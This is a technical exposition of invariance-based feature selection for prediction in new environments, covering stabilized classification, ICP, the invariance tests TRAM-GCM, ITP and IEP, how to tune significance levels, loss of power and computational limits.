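A test can also reject an invariant subset when the model fits badly for some feature values and those values are more common in some environments than in others.

Suppose the probability of an insurance claim is 0.4 for young drivers, 0.1 for middle-aged drivers and 0.4 for old drivers, both in region A and in region B. Age is therefore invariant. Middle-aged drivers make up half of the drivers in A and a tenth of those in B, and the rest are split equally between young and old in both regions. The analyst codes age as 1, 2 or 3 and fits a logistic regression, in which the log-odds of a claim can only rise or fall steadily with age. The best such model has no slope and predicts 0.31 for everyone. The true claim rates are 0.25 in A and 0.37 in B, so the mean residuals are −0.06 and 0.06. With 500 drivers per region, IRD would give a p-value of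 about 0.00004 and wrongly discard age, and more data would make this error more likely.

The prediction-based tests give the same wrong result if their models are equally rigid. In ITP, the region helps predict claims because it indicates how likely a driver is to be middle-aged, which the model for age cannot represent. Adding the region raises the AUC from 0.50 to 0.57. In IEP, a claim helps predict the region for the same reason.

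TRAM-GCM has some protection. If $S$ is invariant, the average product of its residuals is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_Y(X_S)\,\Delta_E(X_S)\big],$$

where $\Delta_Y$ is the error of the model for the outcome and $\Delta_E$ the error of the model for the environment. The average is zero if either model is correct. In the insurance example, a flexible model would learn that 83 percent of middle-aged drivers come from A, compared with 36 percent of the others. The region residuals then average zero in each age group, and the test works even though the model for claims is wrong. If the analyst also uses a logistic regression with a single slope for the region, both models are wrong in the same places and the average product is −0.03, so a large sample again leads to a false rejection.

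Kook and colleagues prove a corresponding guarantee that, in large samples, TRAM-GCM rejects invariant subsets at the chosen rate if the mean squared errors of the models for $Y$ and for the environment both go to zero and their product does so faster than $1/n$. If a correctly specified logistic regression describes $Y$, its error shrinks like $1/n$, so the environment model's error only has to go to zero. If both models are flexible and learn more slowly, the guarantee holds if each error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

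Their other test, TRAM-Wald, has no such protection. It fits one model with terms for the environment and its interactions with the features, and tests whether all these terms are zero. The interaction terms would detect the reversal in the coin example. But in simulations the test rejected invariant subsets too often when the model was only slightly wrong, for instance because it left out a nonlinear effect. Interactions can also be hard to estimate. Kook and colleagues could test only the main effects of the environment when they analysed the survival of about 9,000 critically ill patients, because the models with interactions failed to converge.

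Simple models are a bigger problem for stabilized classification than for ICP. ICP only needs the model to be correct for one subset, the parents of $Y$. Stabilized classification should also keep the stable blanket, and a model that is correct for the parents can be wrong for other subsets. Suppose a logistic regression correctly describes $Y$ given its parents, and a child of $Y$ is normally distributed with a larger variance when $Y=1$. The log-odds of $Y$ then depend on the square of the child's value. A logistic regression that includes the child without a squared term fits poorly, so the test may reject the most useful subset.

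Flexible models are the obvious remedy, and Kühne and colleagues used random forests for both models in TRAM-GCM. Kook and colleagues' theorem does not cover this version, and they leave the extension for future work. In one simulation with forests for survival times, however, the test's false-positive rate stayed within its nominal level. Flexible models also need more data, and with a small sample they can still be wrong in regions with few cases.

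TRAM-GCM protects best against false rejections, while ITP and IEP can detect changes that cancel on average. An analyst could run TRAM-GCM with one of the others and discard a subset if either test rejects it. Each test would then need a lower cutoff to keep the overall rate of false rejections the same. Subsets on which the two tests disagree are worth examining further, for example by looking at the residuals for different feature values in each environment.

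### When the equation for the outcome changes

If the environment changes the equation for $Y$ itself, there is usually no invariant subset for these tests to find. Goddard and colleagues use a different kind of invariance, which exists only for binary outcomes and can still hold in this case.

They look for a feature $X_k$ whose mean, given $Y$ and some other features $X_S$, is the same in every environment. This mean, $h(x, y)$, has one value for $y=0$ and one for $y=1$. In any environment, the average of $X_k$ among cases with $X_S = x$ is a mixture of the two, and the mixing proportion is the probability of $Y=1$. Solving for this probability gives

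$$P_e(Y=1 \mid X_S = x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_e[X_k \mid X_S = x] - h(x,0)}{h(x,1) - h(x,0)}.$$

The analyst can learn $h$ from the labelled training data. The only other quantity on the right is the average of $X_k$ in the new environment, which requires no labels.

In the running example, the second child $W$ is a copy of $Y$ flipped with probability 1/5 in every environment, so its mean is 0.8 if $Y=1$ and 0.2 if $Y=0$. Suppose that in a new environment the equation for $Y$ changes, and $P(Y=1 \mid X_1=1)$ drops from 0.75 to 0.50. A classifier based on $X_1$ would still predict 0.75. But among new cases with $X_1=1$, the share with $W=1$ drops from 0.65 to 0.50, and the formula gives $(0.50-0.20)/(0.80-0.20) = 0.50$, the correct new probability.

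$X_k$ is typically a child of $Y$ whose equation stays the same. Goddard and colleagues prove that the formula holds if $X_k$ equals a fixed function of its parents, including $Y$, plus noise with mean zero, and if $X_S$ consists of the other parents of $X_k$ and any further features that are not descendants of $X_k$. Apart from its mean, the noise distribution may change between environments.

To find suitable pairs of a feature $X_k$ and a subset $S$, they regress $X_k$ on $X_S$ separately for the cases with $Y=0$ and those with $Y=1$. They then use t-tests to compare the mean residual in each environment with that in the others, and accept a pair if no test finds a significant difference after correcting for multiple testing. The accuracy filter and the averaging follow stabilized regression. Like IRD, the invariance test compares mean residuals, so it can miss changes that cancel out.

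The approach also needs a sample of unlabelled cases from the new environment, so it cannot classify the first case that arrives from there. With seven features, it searches 448 pairs instead of 128 subsets. If $h(x,1)$ and $h(x,0)$ are close, the formula divides by a small number, and small errors in the averages become large errors in the probability. The approach uses $X_k$ only to estimate a group's probability, so two new cases with the same $X_1$ but different values of $W$ get the same prediction.

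## How do the two significance levels interact?

Each invariance test produces a p-value, and the analyst chooses the invariance level $\alpha_{\mathrm{inv}}$ below which a subset is discarded. The analyst also chooses the prediction level $\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}}$, which determines how close the other accepted subsets must come to the best one to stay in the ensemble. Kühne and colleagues describe both levels as controlling the size of the ensemble. Raising $\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}}$ can only shrink the ensemble, but raising $\alpha_{\mathrm{inv}}$ can shrink or enlarge it.

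### What each level controls

Raising $\alpha_{\mathrm{inv}}$ discards more subsets, including some that are truly invariant. If the test is valid, the p-value of an invariant subset is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as *Invariant Policy Learning* (2021) notes, so the test rejects an invariant subset in 5 percent of samples at a level of 0.05 and in 20 percent at 0.20. More data do not lower these rates. The benefit of a higher level, rejecting more subsets that are not invariant, depends on the sample size because the p-values of those subsets move towards zero as the sample grows.

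As the invariance level rises from near 0 to near 1, the share of subsets that pass falls from almost all to almost none. Near 0, the method therefore just averages the classifiers that predict best in training.

The prediction level sets a margin around the best accepted subset. If the bootstrap scores are roughly normal, a subset stays in the ensemble when its cross-entropy is no higher than

$$\ell_{\min} + z\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

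where $\ell_{\min}$ is the cross-entropy of the best accepted subset, $s$ is the standard deviation of its loss from case to case, and $n$ is the number of training cases. The multiplier $z$ is 2.33 for $\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}} = 0.01$ and 1.64 for 0.05. It reaches 0 at about 0.5, where only subsets that match the best score remain. Above that, the cutoff is stricter than the best subset's own score, so even the best subset fails and the ensemble is empty.

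The margin also shrinks as the sample grows, so the same $\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}}$ is stricter in a larger one. This is reasonable, since a small difference in scores is less likely to be due to chance when there are more cases.

$\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}}$ is not the error rate of a test, although it looks like a significance level. Suppose two accepted subsets truly predict equally well, and $\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}} = 0.05$. If their losses have the same variance and are uncorrelated, the subset with the worse score misses the cutoff in about 24 percent of samples. If their predictions are almost identical, that subset almost never misses it. The bootstrap measures how much one subset's score varies, whereas a test of equal accuracy would need to measure how much the difference between the two scores varies.

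Neither level limits the error of the final classifier. The invariance level does not limit how often the invariance test keeps an unstable subset, and the prediction test only compares subsets with the best accepted one, which may be unstable.

### How the invariance filter sets the prediction cutoff

The two filters are linked because the best-scoring subset that passes the invariance test sets the prediction cutoff. One wrongly accepted subset with a very good training score can therefore exclude invariant subsets that passed the test easily.

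For a fixed collection of accepted subsets, raising $\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}}$ can only remove members from the ensemble. Lowering $\alpha_{\mathrm{inv}}$ adds subsets to the collection, but if one of the new subsets predicts better than all the others, the cutoff usually becomes stricter, and the ensemble can shrink.

The example with the chain $X_0 \to X_1 \to Y \to X_2$ can show this. Suppose there are 50 cases from each of the three training environments, and $\{X_2\}$ has a p-value of 0.12 in the test. All the larger subsets containing $X_2$ have p-values below 0.05. The three invariant subsets, $\{X_1\}$, $\{X_0,X_1\}$ and $\{X_0\}$, have p-values above 0.20, and their training cross-entropies are 0.562, 0.562 and 0.611, compared with 0.483 for $\{X_2\}$. The empty subset, at 0.664, predicts too poorly to matter.

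With $\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}} = 0.05$, the two invariance levels give these results:

- At $\alpha_{\mathrm{inv}} = 0.20$, the test rejects $\{X_2\}$. The cutoff is 0.626, and all three invariant subsets enter the ensemble.
- At $\alpha_{\mathrm{inv}} = 0.05$, the test accepts $\{X_2\}$. The cutoff moves to 0.558, which all three invariant subsets miss, two of them narrowly. The ensemble consists of $\{X_2\}$ alone.

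An analyst might lower $\alpha_{\mathrm{inv}}$ in order to keep more of the invariant subsets. In this sample, doing so removes all of them.

### The running example with 50 cases per environment

How often this happens depends on the power of the test. The following calculation illustrates this with the original running example, $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, again with 50 cases per training environment. It is based on the example's equations and large-sample approximations, not an experiment. As before, it assumes that the classifiers have learned the exact probabilities in the pooled data and that the bootstrap only recomputes their scores.

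The only invariant subset, $\{X_1\}$, has a training cross-entropy of 0.562, and the unstable subset $\{X_2\}$ has 0.473. A chi-squared test that compares the environments separately for each value of $X_2$ rejects $\{X_2\}$ in roughly 45 percent of samples at $\alpha_{\mathrm{inv}} = 0.05$ and in 73 percent at 0.20. But raising the level to 0.20 also increases how often $\{X_1\}$ is rejected, from one time in twenty to one in five.

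If both subsets pass, $\{X_2\}$ has the better score and determines the cutoff. Its loss has a standard deviation of 0.56, and there are 150 cases, so the cutoffs are

$$0.473 + 1.64 \times \frac{0.56}{\sqrt{150}} \approx 0.549 \quad (\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}} = 0.05),$$

$$0.473 + 2.33 \times \frac{0.56}{\sqrt{150}} \approx 0.580 \quad (\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}} = 0.01).$$

The set $\{X_1\}$ has a cross-entropy of 0.562, which misses the cutoff at a prediction level of 0.05 and meets it at 0.01. Both results are close enough that variation between samples can reverse them. The filter drops $\{X_1\}$ in about 60 percent of samples at 0.05 and in a little under 40 percent at 0.01.

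Keeping $\{X_1\}$ helps, but the average of the two classifiers is still right in only 31 percent of cases at $e = 8$. A low prediction level can reduce the effect of a wrongly accepted subset, but here only the invariance test can prevent the failure.

#### When both features pass together

The subset $\{X_1, X_2\}$ makes the problem worse. It has the best training score, 0.415, and the test is less likely to reject it than $\{X_2\}$ because the same cases are spread over four combinations of values instead of two. The test rejects $\{X_1, X_2\}$ in about 30 percent of samples at $\alpha_{\mathrm{inv}} = 0.05$ and in just under 60 percent at 0.20. Both percentages are rough, since some combinations have only one or two cases in an environment.

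If $\{X_1,X_2\}$ passes the invariance test, the cutoff is about 0.49 for $\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}} = 0.05$ and 0.52 for $\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}} = 0.01$. The filter then drops $\{X_1\}$ in about 95 percent of samples at the 0.05 level and 80 percent at the 0.01 level. Even the cutoff of 0.560 for $\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}} = 0.001$ is slightly too strict to keep $\{X_1\}$. $\{X_2\}$ stays if it also passed the invariance test. Both remaining classifiers predict that $Y$ equals $X_2$, so the ensemble is right in only 20 percent of cases at $e = 8$.

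#### The cost of a lenient prediction level

Always setting $\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}}$ very low also lets in subsets that predict poorly. Suppose the test correctly rejects both subsets containing $X_2$ but accepts the empty subset, as it does in about 86 percent of samples at $\alpha_{\mathrm{inv}} = 0.05$. The best accepted subset is then $\{X_1\}$, and the cross-entropy cutoff is 0.626 for $\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}} = 0.05$ and 0.653 for 0.01. The empty subset has a cross-entropy of 0.647, so it would be excluded at $\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}} = 0.05$ but kept at 0.01.

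In this case the damage is small. Averaging $\{X_1\}$ with the empty subset leaves the accuracy at 75 percent and raises the cross-entropy at $e = 8$ from 0.56 to 0.63. Discarding $\{X_1\}$ in favor of an unstable subset is much worse. A low $\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}}$ therefore makes sense when the sample is small and the invariance test is weak, even if it causes some dilution.

### The same example with 500 cases per environment

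With ten times as much data, the test rejects both $\{X_2\}$ and $\{X_1,X_2\}$ in more than 99.9 percent of samples at $\alpha_{\mathrm{inv}} = 0.05$. In the rare samples where $\{X_2\}$ passes, the cutoff would be 0.497 or 0.507, depending on the prediction level, and $\{X_1\}$ would miss both.

The empty subset still passes in about 15 percent of samples, but the smaller margin now excludes it at either prediction level. The choice between 0.01 and 0.05 therefore makes almost no difference.

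The invariance level still matters, but the analyst would now do better to lower it to 0.01 than to raise it. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.20 catches almost no additional unstable subsets and increases the chance of losing $\{X_1\}$ from 5 to 20 percent. When the test rejects $\{X_1\}$ at the higher level, usually no subset is left. At 0.01, the test would still catch both unstable subsets in more than 99 percent of samples.

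The table shows the four combinations, leaving out $\{X_1,X_2\}$ for simplicity. With 50 cases per environment, including it would make every row worse.

| $\alpha_{\mathrm{inv}}$ | $\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}}$ | 50 cases per environment | 500 cases per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | $\{X_2\}$ passes in 55% of samples and usually joins $\{X_1\}$; the test rejects $\{X_1\}$ in 5% | $\{X_1\}$ alone in 95% of samples |
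| 0.05 | 0.05 | $\{X_2\}$ passes in 55% and usually replaces $\{X_1\}$; the test rejects $\{X_1\}$ in 5% | $\{X_1\}$ alone in 95% |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | $\{X_2\}$ passes in 27% and usually joins $\{X_1\}$; the test rejects $\{X_1\}$ in 20% | $\{X_1\}$ alone in 80% |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | $\{X_2\}$ passes in 27% and usually replaces $\{X_1\}$; the test rejects $\{X_1\}$ in 20% | $\{X_1\}$ alone in 80% |

### Recommended values and defaults

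For stabilized regression with linear models, Pfister and colleagues suggest an invariance level between 0.01 and 0.1 and a prediction level of 0.01. They say that these values worked well empirically and that analysts can adjust them to the setting. But the R package sets both levels to 0.05 by default, according to the manual for version 1.1 (Pfister, 2022, *Stabilizing Regression and Variable Selection*).

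| Use | $\alpha_{\mathrm{inv}}$ | $\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation by Pfister and colleagues | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Their simulations | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Their analysis of mouse genes | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Defaults of the R package | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Light tunnel experiment by Kühne and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The package's default settings therefore make the prediction filter stricter than the original paper recommends. Raising the topk option above its default of 1 lets more subsets through this filter.

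The choice of invariance level within the recommended range can change the result. In the running example with 50 cases per environment, the test rejects $\{X_2\}$ in about 24 percent of samples at a level of 0.01 and in about 59 percent at 0.1. Pfister and colleagues simulated five training environments, with 250 cases each when there were 10 features and 100 each when there were 1,000, so a level of 0.01 may have reduced power less in their simulations than it would in a smaller study. Their recommendations also come from regression with numerical outcomes, and tests for class labels may need different levels.

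Lowering the invariance level to correct for the number of subsets tested usually does more harm than good when the aim is prediction in new environments. With seven features, dividing 0.05 by the 128 subsets gives about 0.0004. At that level, the test wrongly rejects fewer invariant subsets but accepts many more unstable ones.

This problem has occurred in a related method, described in *MOTIF* (2026), for predicting the properties of materials unlike those in the training data. The method tests individual features for invariance and then selects the most predictive of those that pass. In one comparison, at a corrected level of 0.01/24, also about 0.0004, nearly all the features passed, and performance fell to that of the baseline. This is only indirect evidence about stabilized classification, because the MOTIF method tests features one at a time and does not average over subsets.

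### Why cross-validation cannot simply decide

Cross-validation, which analysts often use to choose tuning parameters, can select the wrong value of $\alpha_{\mathrm{inv}}$. If each held-out part contains cases from all the training environments, the unstable features predict those cases well too. In the running example, $\{X_1,X_2\}$ has the best score, so cross-validation favours a value of $\alpha_{\mathrm{inv}}$ low enough for that subset to pass the invariance test.

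Holding out a whole environment at a time seems better suited to the problem, because each classifier is then tested in an environment it was not trained on. For the running example with unlimited data, the table lists each subset's average cross-entropy over the three held-out environments, the worst of the three, and the cross-entropy at $e = 8$ after training on all three.

| Subset | Average held-out | Worst held-out | At $e = 8$ |
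|---|---|---|---|
| $\{X_1\}$ | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.56 |
| $\{X_2\}$ | 0.498 | 0.663 | 1.47 |
| $\{X_1,X_2\}$ | 0.437 | 0.557 | 0.99 |

Both unstable subsets still score better on average than $\{X_1\}$. Judging by the worst held-out environment rules out $\{X_2\}$, but $\{X_1,X_2\}$ still scores slightly better than $\{X_1\}$, although it does much worse at $e = 8$. The training environments are too similar to show how badly $\{X_1,X_2\}$ can fail. More cases from the same three environments would not change these numbers.

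In their simulations, Pfister and colleagues compared their method with anchor regression, a linear method with a tuning parameter that controls how strongly it guards against shifts between environments. They chose this parameter by cross-validation across environments. The shifts were between −1 and 1 in the training environments and between −10 and 10 in the test environments. When the Markov blanket differed from the stable blanket, anchor regression did not generalise, which they attribute to the stronger shifts in the test data.

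Holding out an environment also weakens the invariance test. With three training environments, each round can compare only two. With two, only one is left, so every subset is trivially invariant. Cross-validation would then evaluate a different procedure from the one the analyst plans to use.

Cross-validation can still help to choose $\alpha_{\mathrm{pred}}$ if the accepted subsets are invariant, because the main remaining question is then how much averaging improves the predictions. But the analyst cannot be sure that they are invariant. If an unstable subset has passed the invariance test, cross-validation tends to favour a strict prediction level that keeps this subset and drops the others.

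### Choosing the levels together

There is little evidence on how to tune the two levels jointly. Kühne and colleagues did not tune them. Pfister and colleagues report similar simulation results with a different invariance level, which is reassuring for that setting but does not show how the best invariance level depends on the prediction level. A useful study would vary both levels, the sample size and the strength of the shifts, and measure the error in environments outside the training range.

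Choosing $\alpha_{\mathrm{inv}}$ after looking at the p-values is also a problem, because an analyst who raises the level until an unwanted subset drops out can no longer interpret it as the rate of false rejections. *Invariant Policy Learning* deals with a similar problem when it adjusts a test to increase its power. Making the adjustment on the data used for the test can overfit and invalidate the test's level, so the paper uses one half of the sample for the adjustment and the other for the test.

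The same precaution would work here, but it would reduce the test's power. In the running example with 100 cases per environment, using only half of them for the test would lower the chance of rejecting $\{X_2\}$ at the 0.05 level from about 80 percent to about 45 percent. The analyst would also still not know which level would give the best classifier in a new environment.

An option that takes less computation is to fix the levels in advance, based on the sample size and the relative seriousness of the two kinds of error, and then check how sensitive the result is to them. The p-values, classifiers and prediction scores do not depend on either level, so the analyst can compute them once and then see which subsets enter the ensemble at each pair of levels in a grid. The analyst has to repeat only the bootstrap, and only when the best accepted subset changes.

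A sudden improvement in the best score as $\alpha_{\mathrm{inv}}$ falls can mean that an unstable subset has passed the invariance test. This happens in the example with $X_0$, where lowering the level from 0.20 to 0.05 improves the best training cross-entropy from 0.562 to 0.483 and replaces every member of the ensemble. But the stable blanket can produce the same pattern when it passes only at the lower level, and its p-value falls between 0.05 and 0.20 in 15 percent of samples. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst needs either knowledge of how the features arise or data from an environment that differs more from the others.

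## When does the method lose power?

Low power makes ICP more conservative but stabilized classification less so. In ICP, subsets wrongly accepted as invariant can only shorten the list of causes. In stabilized classification, they join the candidates, and they often do better on the accuracy filter than the invariant subsets.

Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026, *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*) found a related contrast in simulations with a numerical outcome, three environments and 13 features. Methods that look for the features common to all invariant sets, including ICP, rarely selected non-causal features, but the sets they returned were rarely invariant. Methods that pick a single invariant set succeeded in returning one much more often, but selected more non-causal features. Low power explains only part of this contrast, because several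 sets in the simulation were truly invariant and some of them contained non-causal features.

A test mostly misses small instabilities, which should do little harm if the classifier is used in conditions like those in training. Suppose the training environments in the running example are $e = 1.5$, 2 and 2.5. Copying $X_2$ is then right in 85, 80 and 75 percent of cases. Copying $X_1$ is right in 75 percent, so wrongly accepting $\{X_2\}$ does no harm within that range. But at $e = 8$, copying $X_2$ is right in only 20 percent of cases. The harm from a missed instability depends on how much conditions change after training, which the p-values do not measure.

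### Environments that are too few or too similar

The method's power often depends more on how much the environments differ than on how many there are. Each row of the table is based on 300 cases from the running example and the chi-squared test that compares the environments separately for each value of $X_2$. The figures are large-sample approximations.

| Training environments | Cases in each | Power to reject $\{X_2\}$ at the 0.05 level |
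|---|---|---|
| $e = 1, 2, 3$ | 100 | 80% |
| $e = 1, 2$ | 150 | 52% |
| $e = 1, 3$ | 150 | 97% |
| $e = 1.5, 2, 2.5$ | 100 | 24% |

Leaving out $e = 3$ lowers the power, but leaving out $e = 2$ raises it, because this middle environment takes up a third of the cases and adds little contrast. In the last row, the environments differ half as much as in the first row. Power depends roughly on the number of cases times the square of the difference, so the analyst would need about 400 cases per environment to get back to 80 percent power.

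Two very different environments are not always enough, because a feature may be stable across both and change later. Zhang and colleagues simulated linear models with 20 variables and compared 2, 3, 5 and 10 environments. With more environments, their method needed considerably fewer cases per environment to recover the exact set of causes. Part of this gain comes from the larger total sample, since every environment contributed the same number of cases.

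### Small samples and rare classes

A large environment cannot make up for a small one. When an analyst compares a proportion $p$ between two environments with $n_1$ and $n_2$ cases, the variance of the estimated difference is roughly

$$p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right).$$

Two environments with 10,000 and 100 cases give about the same power as two with 200 cases each. The error bounds that Zhang and colleagues prove for their linear method also depend on the number of cases in the smallest environment.

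Rare classes reduce power further. Suppose an analyst has 500 drivers from each of two regions, all with the same features, and the odds of an insurance claim are twice as high in one region as in the other. If the claim rates are 30 and 46 percent, a test at the 0.05 level almost always detects the difference. If the rates are 1 and 2 percent, the test detects it only about a quarter of the time, because the data contain only about 15 claims. The analyst would then need about 2,400 drivers per region for a power of 80 percent.

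Analysts often deal with a rare class by discarding cases from the common one until the two are balanced. This does not add power, and doing it separately in each environment can destroy invariance. In the running example, $Y = 1$ in 30, 35 and 40 percent of cases in the three environments. Balancing the classes within each environment changes $P_e(Y=1 \mid X_1=1)$ from 0.75 in all three to 0.88, 0.85 and 0.82. With enough data, the test would reject $\{X_1\}$, the only invariant subset. Keeping the same fraction of common-class cases in every environment avoids this, because it multiplies the odds by the same factor in each.

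### Large subsets

Tests often have the least power against large subsets. Suppose we add fair coin flips as features to the running example and have 100 cases per environment. The chi-squared test rejects $\{X_2\}$ in about 80 percent of samples, $X_2$ with one coin in about 67 percent, and $X_2$ with three coins in about 38 percent. The relation between $X_2$ and $Y$ is equally unstable each time, but $X_2$ and three coins have 16 combinations of values. Some of these have few cases, so the last figure is rough. All these subsets predict about equally well in training, so any of them that passes the test can displace $\{X_1\}$.

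Large subsets are also difficult for tests based on fitted models, even though these tests don't compare combinations one by one. A random forest needs more cases to learn how the environment alters the outcome's relation to ten features than to two.

The method can also lose power when many features together identify the environment. If ten laboratory measurements predict almost exactly which hospital a patient came from, hardly any patients from different hospitals have similar measurements. TRAM-GCM multiplies the residuals for the outcome by those for the environment. In this case the environment residuals are close to zero, so the test has little power.

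### Features that did not change in training

Larger samples reduce most of these problems. They do not help if the training environments never changed the feature that someone later manipulates, because the subset containing that feature really is invariant in training.

Suppose the training environments in the running example still differ in how often $X_1 = 1$, but the flip rate of $X_2$ is 1/10 in all of them. Then $\{X_1, X_2\}$ is invariant in training and predicts best. Its classifier always predicts that $Y$ equals $X_2$, which is right in 90 percent of cases in every training environment. If the flip rate rises to 8/10 after deployment, the classifier's accuracy falls to 20 percent. A larger training sample only makes the algorithm more likely to drop $\{X_1\}$, whose classifier would still be right in 75 percent of cases.

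Kühne and colleagues acknowledge that invariance in training may not hold in deployment, so their methods may miss the stable blanket even with infinite data. They describe the resulting classifiers as proxies for the one based on the stable blanket. Their light tunnel experiment does not test this failure, because the training environments changed the same two sensor readings that the opponent could later manipulate.

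The problem affects ICP differently, as an example from Zhang and colleagues shows. $X_1$ and $X_3$ cause the outcome, $X_2$ causes $X_3$, and $X_4$ is an effect of the outcome. One environment has no interventions, and the other two have interventions on $X_1$ and $X_2$ respectively. Six subsets of the features are invariant, and three contain $X_4$. With unlimited data, ICP would report only $X_1$, the one feature all six share, so it would miss the cause $X_3$. The most predictive invariant subsets contain $X_4$, so a method that selects them would fail if someone later manipulated $X_4$.

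In US credit scoring, people learned to manipulate a feature that the models relied on. Kühne and colleagues describe how scoring models traditionally treated an account on which the applicant was an authorized user like the applicant's own. For a fee, credit repair companies add applicants, in name only, to a stranger's old, well-maintained account. By one estimate, a single such account moves 28 percent of subprime borrowers into a higher credit-quality segment without changing their repayment behaviour. Records from before this practice, however many lenders or years they covered, could not have shown how the feature would behave once people could buy it.

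An analyst who knows that people can manipulate an effect of the outcome can remove that effect and its descendants before the search, though this can reduce accuracy. In the credit example, excluding authorized-user accounts did not significantly change overall accuracy but significantly reduced it for applicants with two or fewer accounts of their own. The analyst can also run an experiment that changes the suspect feature in one training environment, so that the invariance test may detect the problem.

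### More features, more tests and more errors

Each additional feature doubles the number of subsets, so the search soon becomes slow. Nguyen and Sabuncu timed ICP with a fast linear test and 1,000 cases. It took 0.06 seconds with six features, 30 seconds with 15 and about 30 minutes with 21. At this rate, 30 features would take more than ten days. Flexible classifiers make each test slower. If fitting the models for one subset takes a second, testing all subsets of 20 features takes 12 days.

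The number of wrongly accepted subsets also grows with the number of features. Any given feature appears in half of all subsets, and if it is a manipulated effect of the outcome, the test should reject every subset that contains it. With seven features there are 64 such subsets, and a test with 95 percent power against each accepts about three on average. With 15 features there are 16,384, and even a test with 99 percent power accepts about 160. A single wrongly accepted subset can push the invariant subsets out of the ensemble.

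Screening reduces both problems but can discard features that the method needs. Nguyen and Sabuncu simulated graphs with 100 features and ran ICP on only ten preselected ones. Ten were enough in sparse graphs, where the Markov blanket had about three features on average, but in dense graphs, where it had 27, ICP missed many of the parents. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, 12 of 30 features were causes, so a method that kept only ten could not find them all.

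Screening by correlation ignores invariance, and it can also drop features that are in the stable blanket but uncorrelated with the outcome. In the blood test example, a correlation screen drops age. Without age, the test result is not invariant across the hospitals, so the analyst loses both features. A penalized regression on all the features together can keep age, because age helps to predict the disease once the test result is in the model.

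### Why a fast search cannot always work

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, prove that finding invariant subsets is hard even in a very simple setting. There are two environments and a numerical outcome, and the analyst knows all the covariances exactly. Let $\beta^{(1,S)}$ and $\beta^{(2,S)}$ be the least-squares coefficients for the features in $S$ in the two environments. The problem is to decide whether there is a non-empty subset $S$ with

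$$\beta^{(1,S)} = \beta^{(2,S)} \neq 0.$$

Checking a single subset takes only a short matrix calculation, but the decision problem is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved it in time polynomial in the number of features would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

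The proof starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for the variables makes a logical formula true. Gu and colleagues translate any such formula into two sets of covariances that have an invariant subset exactly when the formula has a solution. The translation also preserves the number of solutions. The problem remains hard when the data determine a unique answer, so the difficulty does not come from having too many invariant subsets.

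In ordinary regression, choosing the best small set of features is also hard, but the lasso can predict well without finding it. Gu and colleagues show that when the features must be invariant, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a reasonable prediction error in every case, unless P = NP. The result concerns the worst case, so fast algorithms may still work on typical data. It also covers only least squares, though the problem is not obviously easier for classification.

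Their own method makes additional assumptions to avoid the worst case. It minimizes

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - \beta^\top X)^2\big] + \gamma \sum_{j} w_k(j)\,|\beta_j|,$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of training environments. The weight $w_k(j)$ is an upper bound on how much predictions vary between environments when the model includes feature $j$, so unstable features get a larger penalty. The number $k$ controls how much computation goes into the weights. A small $k$ is enough if the relations among the features have a certain simple structure, and a larger $k$ requires weaker assumptions.

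With $\gamma = 0$ the method is ordinary least squares on the pooled data, and with a large enough $\gamma$ it gives the invariant solution. With values in between, it uses unstable features to some extent. Gu and colleagues motivate these intermediate values with a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels in photographs. Suppose the background, grass for cows and sand for camels, matches the animal in 95 percent of photographs in one training environment and 70 percent in the other. Ignoring the background is best if it never matches the animal in deployment, but gives up useful information if it matches more than half the time.

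### Searching without testing every subset

The method closest to stabilized classification is *StableMate* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2023), a version of stabilized regression for biological data with many features. Instead of testing every subset, it uses a greedy search with some randomness, improving the current subset step by step. It first selects the features that predict the outcome in the pooled data, then separates the stable ones from the unstable ones. If the first selection is accurate, it doesn't discard any of the stable blanket, because the stable blanket is always part of the Markov blanket.

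In a demonstration with 20 features and 300 cases from each of three environments, StableMate correctly labelled a cause of the outcome as stable and an effect as specific to the environment. Deng and colleagues report that StableMate was faster and more accurate than the original stabilized regression in their benchmarks. A greedy search can still miss the best subset if no single step leads towards it.

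StableMate, a form of stabilized regression, also handles class labels. Deng and colleagues used it to find gut microbes that predict colon cancer consistently across several studies. This was three years before Kühne and colleagues described their method as, to their knowledge, the first stabilized regression for classification. Their method follows the original procedure more closely, because it tests every subset of features.

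Nguyen and Sabuncu reduce the number of tests by using the fact that, among predictors that use no descendants of the outcome, the one based on the direct causes has the smallest expected squared error. Their algorithm, fastICP, starts with all the features. While the test rejects the current set, the algorithm removes up to two features at a time, choosing the removal that most weakens the dependence between the outcome and the environment. Once a set passes, the algorithm removes one feature at a time, at each step keeping the most accurate set that still passes, and stops when any further removal would break invariance.

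With 21 features, fastICP took 0.39 seconds, compared with about 1,800 seconds for ICP. In the yeast data, fastICP could search 100 preselected genes for each outcome instead of ten, and 20 of its 30 most confident predictions were correct.

This search is less suited to stabilized classification. It is designed to find direct causes, so its last stage discards stable effects of the outcome that would improve prediction. It also starts with the full set of features, which a weak test is especially likely to accept. If the test accepts the full set, the first stage removes nothing, and the second tends to keep unstable features because they make predictions more accurate. Nguyen and Sabuncu say their theory assumes accurate tests, and that a wrong test result can mislead the greedy search.

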